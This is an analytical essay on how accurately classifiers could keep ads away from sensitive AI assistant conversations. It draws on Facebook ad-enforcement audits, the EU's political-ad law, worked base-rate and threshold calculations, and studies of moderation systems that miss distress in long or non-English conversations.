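Facebook requires advertisers to declare their political ads, which include ads about social issues that "seek to influence public opinion". Facebook has to detect any undeclared ads. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how well it did this. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Facebook pages between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included elections in the United States and Brazil. Every page had run at least one ad that Facebook listed as political.

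Facebook identified 72,678 undeclared ads as political within two weeks of their first appearance. To check these decisions, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 of these ads from American advertisers, using Facebook's definition. They judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 political. They could not agree on the other 69, even after meeting to discuss them.

To count the political ads that Facebook had missed, researchers looked at who the advertiser was rather than judging each ad's content. Under Facebook's rules, every ad from a politician, party or similar body is political, so they listed the pages that clearly belonged to such advertisers. On those pages they found 116,963 ads that the advertisers had not declared as political and Facebook had not detected.

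If the 55% error rate held worldwide, about 40,200 of Facebook's 72,700 detections were wrong and 32,500 were right, so precision would be 45%. Recall would be 22%, or 32,500 of the 149,500 political ads that Facebook either caught or missed.

Both figures are rough. The precision figure counts the 69 disputed ads as correct detections, and excluding them lowers it to 65 out of 231, or 28%. Recall would probably be lower if the count of misses included charities and businesses, whose political ads are harder to spot. But the audit could not include ads that Facebook had stopped before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. The 22% therefore measures only a second check, on ads that had passed the first, and Facebook's overall recall was presumably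 higher.

Many of the wrongful detections are hard to explain. In the sample, 73 of the 300 ads were for ordinary commercial products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's invitation to look at new models. A few ads, such as one for a shop called Mayors, probably matched a keyword. The disputed ads are more relevant to OpenAI's rule. The researchers often could not decide whether an ad about a social issue was trying to influence opinion or only to inform. Some ads referred to politics incidentally, such as a house listing with a candidate's yard sign in the photograph. OpenAI would probably call the sign a passing reference.

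Facebook's best result was on American pages that described themselves as political, where it missed only 0.85% of political ads, mainly because advertisers had declared nearly all the others. Of the 122,973 ads that political pages worldwide failed to declare, Facebook detected 4.9%. The 0.85% figure is the least relevant to an assistant because ChatGPT users do not declare their conversations political, and a placement classifier has to make every decision itself.

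Results also varied greatly between countries. In Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, Facebook missed between 30% and 45% of ads from political pages. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that its models may have had too little training data in some languages and may not have recognised topics that are sensitive only locally. The researchers could not separate these causes from others, such as the extra attention Facebook may give to a country during an election.

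*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with harmless ads. Before the 2018 American midterms, researchers had people try to place ads unrelated to elections on Facebook and Google, including ads for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of 238. Google prohibited none, which may mean that it was more accurate or that it was hardly enforcing its policy. Facebook's rate of about 4% isn't directly comparable to the 55% in the later audit, because the 4% is a share of harmless ads and the 55% is a share of detected ads. Since most ads are harmless, wrongly stopping even a few percent of them can produce more wrongful detections than correct ones.

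### The European definition

The European Union defined political advertising in Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires labels on political ads and public information on who paid for them, and it restricts targeting. It does not ban political ads, and it relies on advertisers to declare truthfully whether an ad is political, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* explains.

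An ad can be political because of who is behind it or because of its purpose. An ad by or for a party, candidate, elected official or other political actor counts unless it is purely private or purely commercial. An ad from anyone counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations, which means it must be both capable of having this effect and intended to have it.

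Article 8 requires all of a message's features to be considered when judging its purpose. It lists seven: content, sponsor, language, context (including timing), means of distribution, target audience and objective. Official information on how to take part in an election does not count as political advertising. Neither do personal opinions or editorial content, unless someone else pays for them.

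The regulation covers only political ads, so it would not stop a mattress ad from appearing beside a political chat. But it shows how much information lawmakers thought necessary to judge purpose. An assistant's classifier has the content, the language and some of the context, but no sponsor to look up and often no information about whether anyone besides the user will read what the assistant writes.

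Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation applied. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, argued for the company that the definition could cover so many issues that the ads "would be difficult to reliably identify at scale". Google also lacked reliable data on local elections across 27 countries. Meta announced the same decision in July 2025, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, and carried it out on 6 October. It objected more to the limits on targeting, which it said would make ads less relevant to the people who saw them.

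Both companies had opposed parts of the law and had reason to call it unworkable. After withdrawing, they still had to recognise political ads in order to refuse them, a task Google had called difficult.

### Missed and blocked ads since the withdrawal

Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) report in *The Houdini Ads* that the withdrawal removed most political advertising in Hungary, but that some advertisers found ways around it. The most active was the National Resistance Movement, which the researchers describe as a proxy organised by the Hungarian government. Between 10 October and 4 December 2025, it launched 76 Facebook ads for eight AI-generated videos. Meta removed 47 of the ads, but 18 of those had already run for at least a week.

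In one of the movement's ads, a cartoon fox tells animals living beside the river Tisza how much property tax they will have to pay, and they conclude that moving there was a mistake. Tisza is also the name of the main opposition party, which the government accused of planning to raise taxes, so Hungarian viewers would have understood the cartoon at once. A classifier that did not know the party's name would treat the cartoon as just a story about animals.

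A lack of local knowledge cannot explain all the errors. The movement ran another video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta later classed 21 as political and 9 as non-political. Hunyadi and colleagues suggest possible causes, including weak algorithms, unwillingness to act, and low investment in small markets with their own languages.

The political ads that platforms missed in Cyprus look easier to catch. Before the parliamentary election of May 2026, two researchers searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and of all 753 candidates. Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that they found at least 2,457 political ads that had passed Meta's checks and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political ads worldwide since 2019. Candidates had bought many of the Meta ads through their official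 accounts, and one kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads while they were running. In the 30 hours after the researchers met with the company, 687 takedown notices appeared.

The project took each of the two researchers about a month. If a search for names can find thousands of ads that Meta missed, Meta probably failed in Cyprus more because it made too little effort than because an ad's purpose is hard to judge.

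The researchers found only one violating advertiser on Google, with 15 ads. They attribute this to Google's checks on who advertisers are, whereas Meta seemed to judge only the content of the ads. Identity checks alone are not enough. In Hungary, Google approved an ad from the prime minister's office that accused "the West's puppets" of wanting to raise taxes. An assistant could hardly apply the method to its users, because checking whether they are politically active would require collecting information about their political opinions, which EU law strictly protects.

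Meta has also blocked ads that it arguably should have allowed. When its ban began, it approved none of the ads from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. After Faktograf changed its approach, it could advertise most of its articles on Croatian and European politics. Meta continued to refuse ads for articles about American politics, including all those on President Trump's threats towards Greenland. Ads for fact-checks cover the same subjects and use many of the same words as ads meant to influence votes, though they are not obviously meant to do so themselves.

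### Excluding politics by subject

These errors are an argument for a broad exclusion. If a system cannot reliably determine why someone is talking about politics, it should keep ads out of every conversation about politics. That rule would match what OpenAI promised at launch and would protect the woman who has lost faith in her party. It would also apply equally to the voter and the volunteer who ask about a candidate's housing votes, so the classifier would not have to distinguish between them.

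The argument is strongest for elections, parties and politicians. Sosnovik and Goga's volunteers agreed well on ads about these topics, and a list of names was enough to find thousands of such ads in Cyprus. But OpenAI's rule depends on purpose for these topics and excludes social issues by subject, although the volunteers agreed least on ads about social issues. The rule might be easier to apply if it excluded elections, parties and politicians by subject and social issues by purpose.

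Excluding social issues by subject requires a list of the contentious ones, which differs between countries. A question about gun ownership is more divisive in Texas than in Japan. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) reports that Meta has drawn up lists of sensitive topics for the EU and for fourteen individual countries as part of its political ad rules. OpenAI's policy has a single entry on contentious issues that covers every country where ChatGPT carries ads.

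The usual objection to a broad exclusion is that it takes advertising income away from news and civic information. News publishers have had this problem for years, because many advertisers use lists of blocked words to keep their ads away from upsetting stories. In spring 2020 Newsworks, which promotes British newspapers to advertisers, estimated that such blocking on coronavirus stories could cost the newspapers £50 million in three months.

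In an assistant, though, the operator loses the income first. A user who asks how to register to vote in Ohio gets the same answer with or without a mattress ad beneath it. News publishers would lose money only if the operator shared its ad revenue with them, or if they wanted to advertise subscriptions beside conversations about current events. The operator might respond to lower income by giving free users fewer messages, which would limit civic questions too.

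Civil society groups have made a related complaint about Google and Meta. In Liberties' *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, a group of organisations warned that Google's decision would limit access to diverse political debate. The *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meta's Decision to Stop Serving Political Ads* (2025) raised similar concerns about a growing imbalance online. These are objections to an advertiser rule, which prevents charities and campaigns from paying to be heard. They would also apply to OpenAI's refusal of political and government ads, but they don't justify placing ads for ordinary products beside a conversation about an election.

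An operator could reduce the cost of a broad exclusion by exempting practical questions, such as where to vote or how to claim a deduction. The classifier would then have to decide whether someone who asks why her polling station has closed wants directions to another one or is accusing the county of suppressing votes.

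## How accurate a placement classifier would have to be

A placement classifier can be right about almost every conversation and still let thousands of ads a day appear where the operator has promised none. That total depends on the number of conversations, the share that are sensitive, and the classifier's error rates.

### One day of conversations

Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 5% are sensitive. Its classifier catches 95% of the sensitive conversations and wrongly blocks ads in 2% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how well any company's classifier works.

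The classifier catches 4.75 million of the 5 million sensitive conversations and misses 250,000. It also wrongly blocks ads in 1.9 million of the 95 million ordinary ones. In total, it blocks ads in 6.65 million conversations, of which 4.75 million are sensitive, so its precision is about 71%.

A sensitive conversation that the classifier misses won't always show an ad. If one in five conversations eligible for ads shows one, 50,000 ads a day appear beside sensitive conversations, or about 18 million a year.

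An ad rate of one in five falls between two rates published by companies that sell marketing tools. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* covers more than 401,000 prompts run in May and June, and *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) covers 50,006 commercial prompts. Ordinary use probably produces fewer ads, because only 6.9% of conversations showed an intention to buy something, according to *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026).

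An average ad rate may still understate how often ads appear in the conversations that the classifier misses. Ad rates vary greatly by subject, and the rate in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) is one of the high ones. A classifier is most likely to overlook distress in chats that are mainly about shopping, which also attract ads, such as a chat where a woman choosing a mattress mentions that her husband has left.

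The figure of 100 million conversations is probably low for ChatGPT as a whole, though not all of its users see ads. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare alone, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

To cut the 50,000 ads to 1,000 a day, the classifier would need a recall of 99.9%. To cut them to one a day, it would need a recall of 99.9999%, which means missing only five of the 5 million sensitive conversations. At this scale, no classifier would let OpenAI keep its flat promise of no ads in sensitive chats. OpenAI concedes in its ad policy that "no review system is perfect" and describes how it looks for "potential misses".

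### Why rare categories have low precision

Suppose the operator builds a separate classifier for a rare category, such as conversations about suicide, and that category makes up 0.1% of the total. Recall is again 95%, but this classifier wrongly blocks only 0.5% of other conversations. It catches 95,000 of the 100,000 sensitive conversations and misses 5,000. It also wrongly blocks 499,500 others, so its precision is only about 16%, meaning that about five out of six blocked conversations have nothing to do with suicide.

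Precision falls because ordinary conversations far outnumber sensitive ones. There are 19 ordinary conversations for each sensitive one when 5% are sensitive, and 999 when 0.1% are. The suicide classifier is a quarter as likely to block an ordinary conversation by mistake, but it processes more than fifty times as many ordinary conversations for each one it should block.

The same relation can be written as a formula:

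sensitive blocks per wrongful block = (recall ÷ share of ordinary conversations blocked) × (sensitive conversations ÷ ordinary conversations)

In the 5% category, the classifier blocks 2.5 sensitive conversations for every ordinary one (47.5 × 1/19). In the 0.1% category, it blocks 0.19 sensitive conversations for every ordinary one (190 × 1/999). To reach 71% precision in the 0.1% category with the same recall, it could wrongly block only about one in 2,600 ordinary conversations.

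OpenAI made the same point about its own safety systems in October 2025, comparing them to medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A wrongful block only leaves a reply without an ad, whereas a false alarm in medicine can lead to a biopsy. The 499,500 wrongful blocks are half a percent of the day's conversations, so an operator would lose little ad revenue.

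Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The suicide classifier correctly labels 99.5% of all conversations, but a system that never blocked ads would be right in 99.9% of them while allowing ads in every conversation about suicide.

### How many conversations are sensitive

The 5% in the example is close to OpenAI's figure from January, when it reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. It also reported that one in four weekly users asked about healthcare. That share is much larger because those users mostly use ChatGPT for other things, so the base rate for users is a poor estimate of the base rate for messages or conversations.

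Newer figures from the United States are higher. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of volunteers had shared over a year. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them. The share rose to 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health topics, including emotional support.

Neither share measures how many conversations OpenAI's policy excludes from ads, which depends mostly on what users disclose. Within the 22%, about a quarter of conversations asked about a symptom or condition and a fifth were for emotional support, or about 5.5% and 4.4% of all conversations. Some of them would be too general or too mild to count under the policy, so 5% is a reasonable guess for health and distress together, but it could easily be too low. Many also concern other people, and the policy covers relatives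 and close friends. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about someone else's healthcare.

Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. More than half of these were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Those about society at large made up about 3.4% of all conversations, and OpenAI's rule against ads beside advocacy and campaigning would cover only some of them.

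A broader definition of the exclusion zone improves precision but also produces more misses. If it covered the full 22%, a classifier with the same error rates as in the 5% example would have a precision of 93%. It would also miss 1.1 million conversations a day, and 220,000 ads would appear in conversations that the operator had promised to keep free of ads.

The most serious categories are far rarer. OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025:

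| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of messages is lower than the share of users, even though the message figure uses a wider definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The example's 0.1% is in the range of the shares for users. If the classifier judged single messages and only 0.01% of them were sensitive, its precision would fall from 16% to about 2%.

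OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, partly because such conversations are hard to detect. The classifier in the suicide example flags 594,500 conversations a day, so an operator that counted the flags would think the category was six times as common as it is.

Base rates also change with time and place. In the Rutgers panel, health rose to about one conversation in eight at 5 and 6 in the morning, and the share about politics rose and fell with the news. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that health and wellness was the largest topic in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests after July 2024, and practical advice now leads with 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). An operator that measured its classifier's precision in 2024 would have to measure it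 again.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

An operator can work out where to set the threshold if it can say how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a conversation is sensitive, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_block the cost of a wrongful block. Allowing ads has an expected cost of p × C_miss, because it is a mistake only if the conversation is sensitive. Blocking them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

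p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block ads whenever the probability that a conversation is sensitive exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. That includes a conversation that is 97% likely to be ordinary.

The threshold of 0.5 in the mattress example makes sense only if showing an ad in a sensitive conversation is as bad as withholding one from an ordinary conversation. The woman whose husband had left scored 0.4, so she saw an ad. A threshold of 0.02 would have blocked that ad, but it would also have blocked the ad for the man who said his old mattress was killing him.

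A threshold of 2% is also below the 5% base rate. If the classifier has no evidence about a conversation, perhaps because the user has only asked whether ChatGPT can help with something, its best estimate is still 5%. Under these assumptions, the operator should show no ad until there is evidence that the conversation is ordinary.

The formula needs true probabilities, but a classifier's scores often aren't true probabilities. A score of 0.4 is a true probability if about 40 of every 100 conversations with that score are sensitive. Engineers often train classifiers on samples with a much higher share of sensitive conversations than normal traffic, because otherwise there would be too few to learn from. If half the sample is sensitive but only 5% of real traffic is, a conversation with no telling features scores 0.5 when its true probability is 0.05. The operator has to correct the scores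 for this difference and update the correction whenever the share of sensitive conversations in real traffic changes.

The next table compares four policies for the 100 million conversations in the 5% example. The cautious classifier's lower threshold raises its recall to 99% but makes it wrongly block 10% of ordinary conversations. These figures are invented too. The last three columns show the weighted total of a day's mistakes, in millions, where one wrongful block counts as 1.

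| Policy | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | 50 times | 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads allowed everywhere | 5 million | 0 | 50 | 250 | 10,000 |
| Original classifier | 250,000 | 1.9 million | 4.4 | 14.4 | 501.9 |
| Cautious classifier | 50,000 | 9.5 million | 10 | 12 | 109.5 |
| No ads at all | 0 | 95 million | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The cautious classifier is better than the original one when a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a wrongful block, even though its precision is only 34%. Showing no ads becomes the best of the four options when a miss is more than 1,710 times as bad. That ratio is high but not absurd for a person in a suicidal crisis. An operator could reasonably set a different threshold for each category and be far more cautious about suicide than about tax policy.

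### Who decides how bad a miss is

The operator chooses the ratio when it sets a threshold, even if no one at the company writes the ratio down. OpenAI gives no threshold or error rate in its placement rules, so people outside the company cannot work out what ratio it uses.

The operator can measure the cost of a wrongful block in money. OpenAI reported in August that its ads were earning $1 billion a year. If all ordinary conversations earned about the same, wrongly blocking 2% of them would cost about $20 million a year, and blocking 10% would cost $100 million. At the example's rate of 1.9 million wrongful blocks a day, $20 million a year is about three cents per block. An operator that counts a miss as 50 times as bad as a wrongful block is then valuing the harm of a miss at about $1.50.

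Someone who has just told ChatGPT that her cancer is back might rate the harm of an ad much higher. Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* worried that companies would use their questions to advertise products for sexual and reproductive health. A wrongful block does a user almost no harm, since few people mind a missing ad. If it did none at all, the threshold would be zero and the assistant would show no ads. But users also benefit from the free service that ads help to fund. Free users who have not opted out have accepted ads in general, though not necessarily ads beside a diagnosis.

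The operator also bears only part of the harm of a miss. It may lose a user's trust, get bad publicity or face a regulator, but mostly when someone notices the ad and complains. A woman who sees an ad for a meal kit below a conversation about her biopsy may find it tasteless without knowing that it broke a rule. If the operator bears the harm of only one miss in 100, a ratio of 50 for the user becomes 0.5 for the operator, and the threshold rises from 2% to 67%.

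The formula assigns no loss to a correct block, although the operator still loses the revenue from that ad. An operator that cares only about revenue would count that loss and block only when p is greater than C_block / C_miss. This hardly changes the threshold when C_miss is 50 times C_block, but if C_miss is no greater than C_block, the operator would never block anything.

OpenAI tells users that it puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue, which would imply a high ratio and a low threshold. It also has a long-term reason to be cautious, because people who stop confiding in ChatGPT may stop using it. If OpenAI published the threshold, or at least its target recall for each category, others could judge whether it does what it tells users.

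### Checking every turn

An ad can appear below any reply, so the system has to check the conversation at every turn. Suppose a man discusses his depression for ten turns, and the classifier has a 2% chance of missing the topic at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 18% over ten turns (1 − 0.98^10) and about 45% over thirty. If one in five of the replies that the classifier clears carries an ad, the chance that he sees at least one ad in ten turns is about 4%.

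The classifier's errors are usually not independent, because it reads much of the same text each time. If the way the man writes about his depression leads it to misclassify the third turn, it will probably misclassify the fourth too. OpenAI has said that when its safeguards fail to block harmful content, it is usually because a classifier underestimates how serious the content is. An error like that tends to last until the user says something more explicit.

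In the extreme case, errors are fully linked: the classifier misses 2% of sensitive conversations at every turn and catches the rest at every turn. The man's chance of at least one miss is then 2% instead of 18%. With 5 million such conversations a day of ten turns each, the classifier still misses a million turns a day. Independent errors would spread those misses over about 915,000 conversations, usually one per conversation, while fully linked errors would put them all in 100,000. The people in those 100,000 conversations could see ads throughout, and they may have something in common, such as a dialect or an indirect way of describing distress.

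The operator can reduce the risk of a miss by keeping a conversation closed to ads once the classifier has blocked it. If the man's conversation is sensitive from the start and errors are independent, his chance of at least one miss falls from 18% to 2%, because a correct block at the first turn stays in place for the other nine. But wrongful blocks also last. With a 2% chance of a wrongful block at each turn, about 18% of ordinary ten-turn conversations would be closed to ads at some point and stay closed.

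Misses also add up over separate conversations. Suppose a woman in cancer treatment asks ChatGPT about it once a week. If the classifier misses 5% of her conversations and one in five of those shows an ad, she has a 1% chance each week of seeing an ad beside a conversation about her cancer. Over a year, again assuming independent errors, her chance of seeing at least one is about 41%.

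## What content-moderation classifiers get wrong

Without error rates from OpenAI, the best evidence on how many sensitive conversations its placement classifier is likely to miss comes from similar systems. The most similar are content-moderation classifiers, which companies use to detect hate, threats, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm in text from people and AI models. Researchers have tested several of them on mental health conversations, which a placement classifier also has to recognise.

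### Therapy sessions

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on transcripts of 258 real counselling sessions. One was OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service that developers use to check text. The other two, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, are models that anyone can download. In 154 sessions the counsellor showed empathy and followed the client's perspective, while in the other 104 the counsellor mostly gave directions or potentially harmful advice.

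OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2% of the material as unsafe and ShieldGemma 1%, but Llama Guard flagged 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", its category for medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, it would have flagged about 3%. The systems therefore disagreed mainly because Meta had put advice on its list of unsafe content, and much less because they interpreted the sessions differently. OpenAI made a similar change to its list for ads in April, when it stopped blocking ads around medical advice by default. That change may have affected its placement classifier's results just as sharply.

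Kim and colleagues also marked which of the counsellors' responses were toxic or inappropriate. OpenAI's endpoint caught 9% of the marked responses, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard caught more because it flagged more responses overall, including acceptable ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad responses it caught and the share of acceptable ones it let through, was 0.51, while random guessing would score 0.5. A small model that the researchers trained for the task caught 51%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

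These recall figures are of little use for judging ad placement, because they concern the counsellor's behaviour and not the client's distress. The flag rates are more useful. Most people would want no ads in a therapy session, yet two of the three systems flagged 2% or less of the material. That is reasonable for moderation, since a client who tells a counsellor about her despair has written nothing harmful. But an operator that reused either classifier to place ads would allow them in nearly every such session.

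### Crisis messages and indirect wording

Moderation systems do look for one kind of distress, the risk of suicide and self-harm. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared three systems on 1,800 short messages, half of which described a mental health crisis. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 42% of the crises and wrongly flagged one of the 900 ordinary messages. A model from Nvidia caught 76% but wrongly flagged 220. A filter built for the purpose by Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work, caught 99% and wrongly flagged seven.

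The test favoured Verily's filter because the company had generated the messages itself with language models, and its definition of a crisis included neglect and psychosis, which general moderation systems may have no category for. OpenAI's recall ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the type of crisis. On a second set of 794 messages, written by people, OpenAI's endpoint caught 88%. Verily's filter still caught 98%, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the ordinary messages instead of under 1%. If 2% of all messages were crises, its precision would fall from 72% to about 12%. Recall and precision measured on one set of messages are therefore a poor guide to a system's performance on another.

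Nine in ten of Verily's crisis messages were explicit, such as "I want to kill myself", but people are often less direct. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested how four language models responded to signs of crisis in 17 scenarios. On average they recognised 37% of direct statements but 14% of indirect signs, such as a mention of stockpiling pills, and all four did worse on indirect signs. This drop matters more than the absolute figures, because the models are more than a year old and another model scored their replies.

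Real conversations contain stranger cases than researchers tend to invent. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. Ash has a separate classifier that monitors users' messages for suicide and self-harm. A fast model based on embeddings picks out possible cases, and a slower language model confirms them.

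The researchers had another language model search the sessions for signs of risk. Of the sessions that model picked out, the classifier had already caught 456, and clinicians confirmed 80 more that the classifier had missed. The classifier's recall was therefore 85% if all 456 were genuine, but clinicians did not review them, so the true figure may be lower.

One user had described a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later mentioned only the symbols, the classifier did not flag the message, but Ash recognised the code and offered crisis resources. Ash offered such resources in 77 of the 80 sessions the classifier missed. The model that writes the answer can evidently detect distress that a separate classifier overlooks. OpenAI keeps its ad system apart from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, so its placement classifier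 may not benefit from what that model detects. If the two systems share no information, an ad could appear under an answer that recommends a helpline.

### Distress spread over a long conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. This weakness affects the model that writes the answers. An ad-placement classifier doesn't have to sustain a behaviour for hours, but it still has to find a few important remarks in an ever longer text.

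OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving danger to other people. It does not give the rates before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these conversations still go wrong.

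Those figures concern people in acute danger, but OpenAI's ad rule also covers people who are having a bad time. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested these less acute cases with the help of three community mental health workers. They wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday matters, such as replying to a friend or making a meal from pasta and an egg. They then added five remarks that pointed to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions sleeping badly, eating little, having trouble concentrating, lacking motivation and avoiding people.

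The researchers intended each remark to fall short of a crisis. The support workers thought the five together always called for at least a gentle suggestion to seek help, and usually for more. In some runs, all five remarks appeared in the last message, and in others they were spread over the conversation. The table shows the share of final replies that suggested any support, and the share that did as much as the support workers expected.

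| Model | Any support suggested: remarks together | Spread out | Met the workers' standard: remarks together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, so the drop is a failure of the models. For ads, the columns on any support are more relevant than those on the stricter standard, because a placement classifier only has to notice that something is wrong. Even by that looser measure, GPT-5.5 suggested no support in 29% of the conversations with scattered remarks.

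A model can also notice distress but not mention it because the user asked about pasta, so a classifier that only judges whether the user is vulnerable might do better than these replies suggest. Peart and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning and used the developer interface, without any extra safety systems ChatGPT may have. Five remarks in 21 turns is quite a lot of evidence, though, and a real user may make only two in a hundred turns.

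*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with messages about suicide. Peart and colleagues report that assistants in that study intervened appropriately in 42% of cases when they received each message separately, 50% when they received the messages as a conversation, and 88% when a single prompt contained them all. That prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

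An operator could copy this method by combining a user's messages into one text for the classifier. This might also save time, which matters when the ad has to load with the answer. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trained the safety classifier Qwen3Guard on dialogues compressed from about 3,100 tokens to 175, and the classifier's score rose from 54.9% to 93.8%. The gain depended heavily on the model and the format of the compressed text, so an operator would have to test its own model and format.

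If a classifier flags a risky conversation late, an ad may already have appeared. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, measured this delay in a system made by the company Sword Health. They tested it on simulated conversations about self-harm and harm to others, in which psychologists had labelled each turn. The system caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns. In 35% of the risky conversations, it raised its first flag at least one turn after the psychologists did, and in 21%, at least two turns after.

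The system was not always at fault, because psychologists who agreed that a conversation was risky chose the same starting turn only 61% of the time. Areias and colleagues found that the system did no worse in longer conversations, though only 47 had 19 turns or more. If an ad-placement classifier had the same delays, its recall by conversation would look good even though many users saw an ad just after their first disclosure. A cautious operator could wait several turns before showing any ad.

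Waiting does not help if the clearest signs come last. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, showing them a little more of each chat at a time. The models recognised harmless chats from the first 30%, but often failed to recognise suicide attempts, the most serious category, until they had most of the chat.

### Languages other than English

ChatGPT shows ads around the world, so its placement classifier has to work in many languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five freely available moderation systems in eleven languages. The tests used hateful statements that contained no slurs or swear words, and harmless statements that resembled hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table shows results for two of the stronger systems.

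| Language | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters): hate missed | Harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| Polish | 19% | 31% | 3% | 64% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

In Hindi written in Latin letters, Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the hateful statements and 20% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. In nine of the languages, the version with 8 billion parameters separated hateful from harmless statements much better than the one with 0.6 billion, but in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi it did little or no better. More training data may not be enough either, since PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

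These systems check requests to AI models and do not specialise in hate speech, so their figures do not estimate how well a placement classifier would perform. The harmless statements were also chosen to be difficult. However, the weakness in particular languages is likely to carry over, because a classifier that performs poorly in Arabic will also have trouble recognising grief in Arabic. By contrast, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) finds that AI models' safeguards in other languages tend to lag only slightly behind those in English, but it tested whether models gave acceptable answers, not how well they sorted messages.

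An average over all languages would hide a failure in one of them, so an operator needs to measure recall in each language separately. The test sets also have to be large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, and researchers tested 100 messages in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured error rates.

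### Uneven errors across groups

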